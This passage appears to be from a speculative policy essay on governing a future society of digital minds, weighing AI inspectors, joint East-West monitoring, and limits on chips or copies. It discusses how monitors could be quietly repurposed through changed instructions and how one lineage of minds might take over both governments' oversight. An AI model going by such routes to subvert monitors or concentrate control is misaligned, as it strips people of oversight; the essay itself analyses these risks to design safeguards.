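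Inspectors that forget what they see improve on human police, who may gossip or blackmail. But whoever writes the list of crimes decides what the inspectors report. A small change to its instructions could make an inspector that looks for unlicensed minds start looking for dissidents. Publishing the source code would expose the change only if people could verify that the inspector in their computer was running the published version, and it would protect them only if they could refuse any other version.

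Shared control helps more, because it gives somebody the power to refuse. If every inspection team includes monitors from both East and West, neither government can secretly rewrite the instructions. Bostrom and Shulman similarly want joint supervision of autonomous security forces to prevent coups. But this protection depends on the partners remaining independent. If one lineage won most of East's auctions and later took over West's government, all the monitors might be copies of the same mind. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies within its domain as a precaution against going wrong. Letting East and West run their own systems would help preserve those differences.

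A promise to intervene only when somebody breaks the ceiling restricts how the singleton uses its power but leaves the power in place, so it would be more convincing if the singleton lacked the means to do much else. A singleton that could only withhold new chips would be less dangerous than one with a switch on every chip, because its victims could organise resistance until their existing hardware wore out, whereas a switch could stop them at once.

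The singleton would need some surveillance even without a ceiling, because it has to prevent war. How much more a ceiling would require depends on what it limits and on what wars are like.

| Task | What the singleton must watch | What it can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent war with armies and missiles | Weapons, large factories, troop movements | Most small computers |
| Prevent attacks with cheap software or engineered diseases | Possibly every computer and laboratory | Almost nothing |
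| Limit computing power | Chip factories, chip sales, data centres | A few per cent of chips |
| Limit the number of minds | What each computer is running | A few per cent of minds |
| Prevent miserable minds | What the minds on each computer experience | Nothing, if every victim counts |

If war still requires armies and missiles, limiting computing power would moderately extend the singleton's work. The singleton would have to track chips but not inspect what is on them. It would still gain great influence over its inhabitants, because digital minds need chips as humans need food. Limiting the number of minds would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to look inside computers that pose no military threat.

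Bostrom and Shulman point out that conquest could be more profitable between digital societies, because an attacker could hack or replace a population of digital minds and keep the hardware intact. Bostrom and colleagues also consider weapons that could destroy humanity and would be cheap to build once invented. To prevent either kind of attack, the singleton might have to inspect almost every computer even without a ceiling on copying. Adding a ceiling would then require little extra surveillance, but far more people would probably want to break it than would want to start a war.
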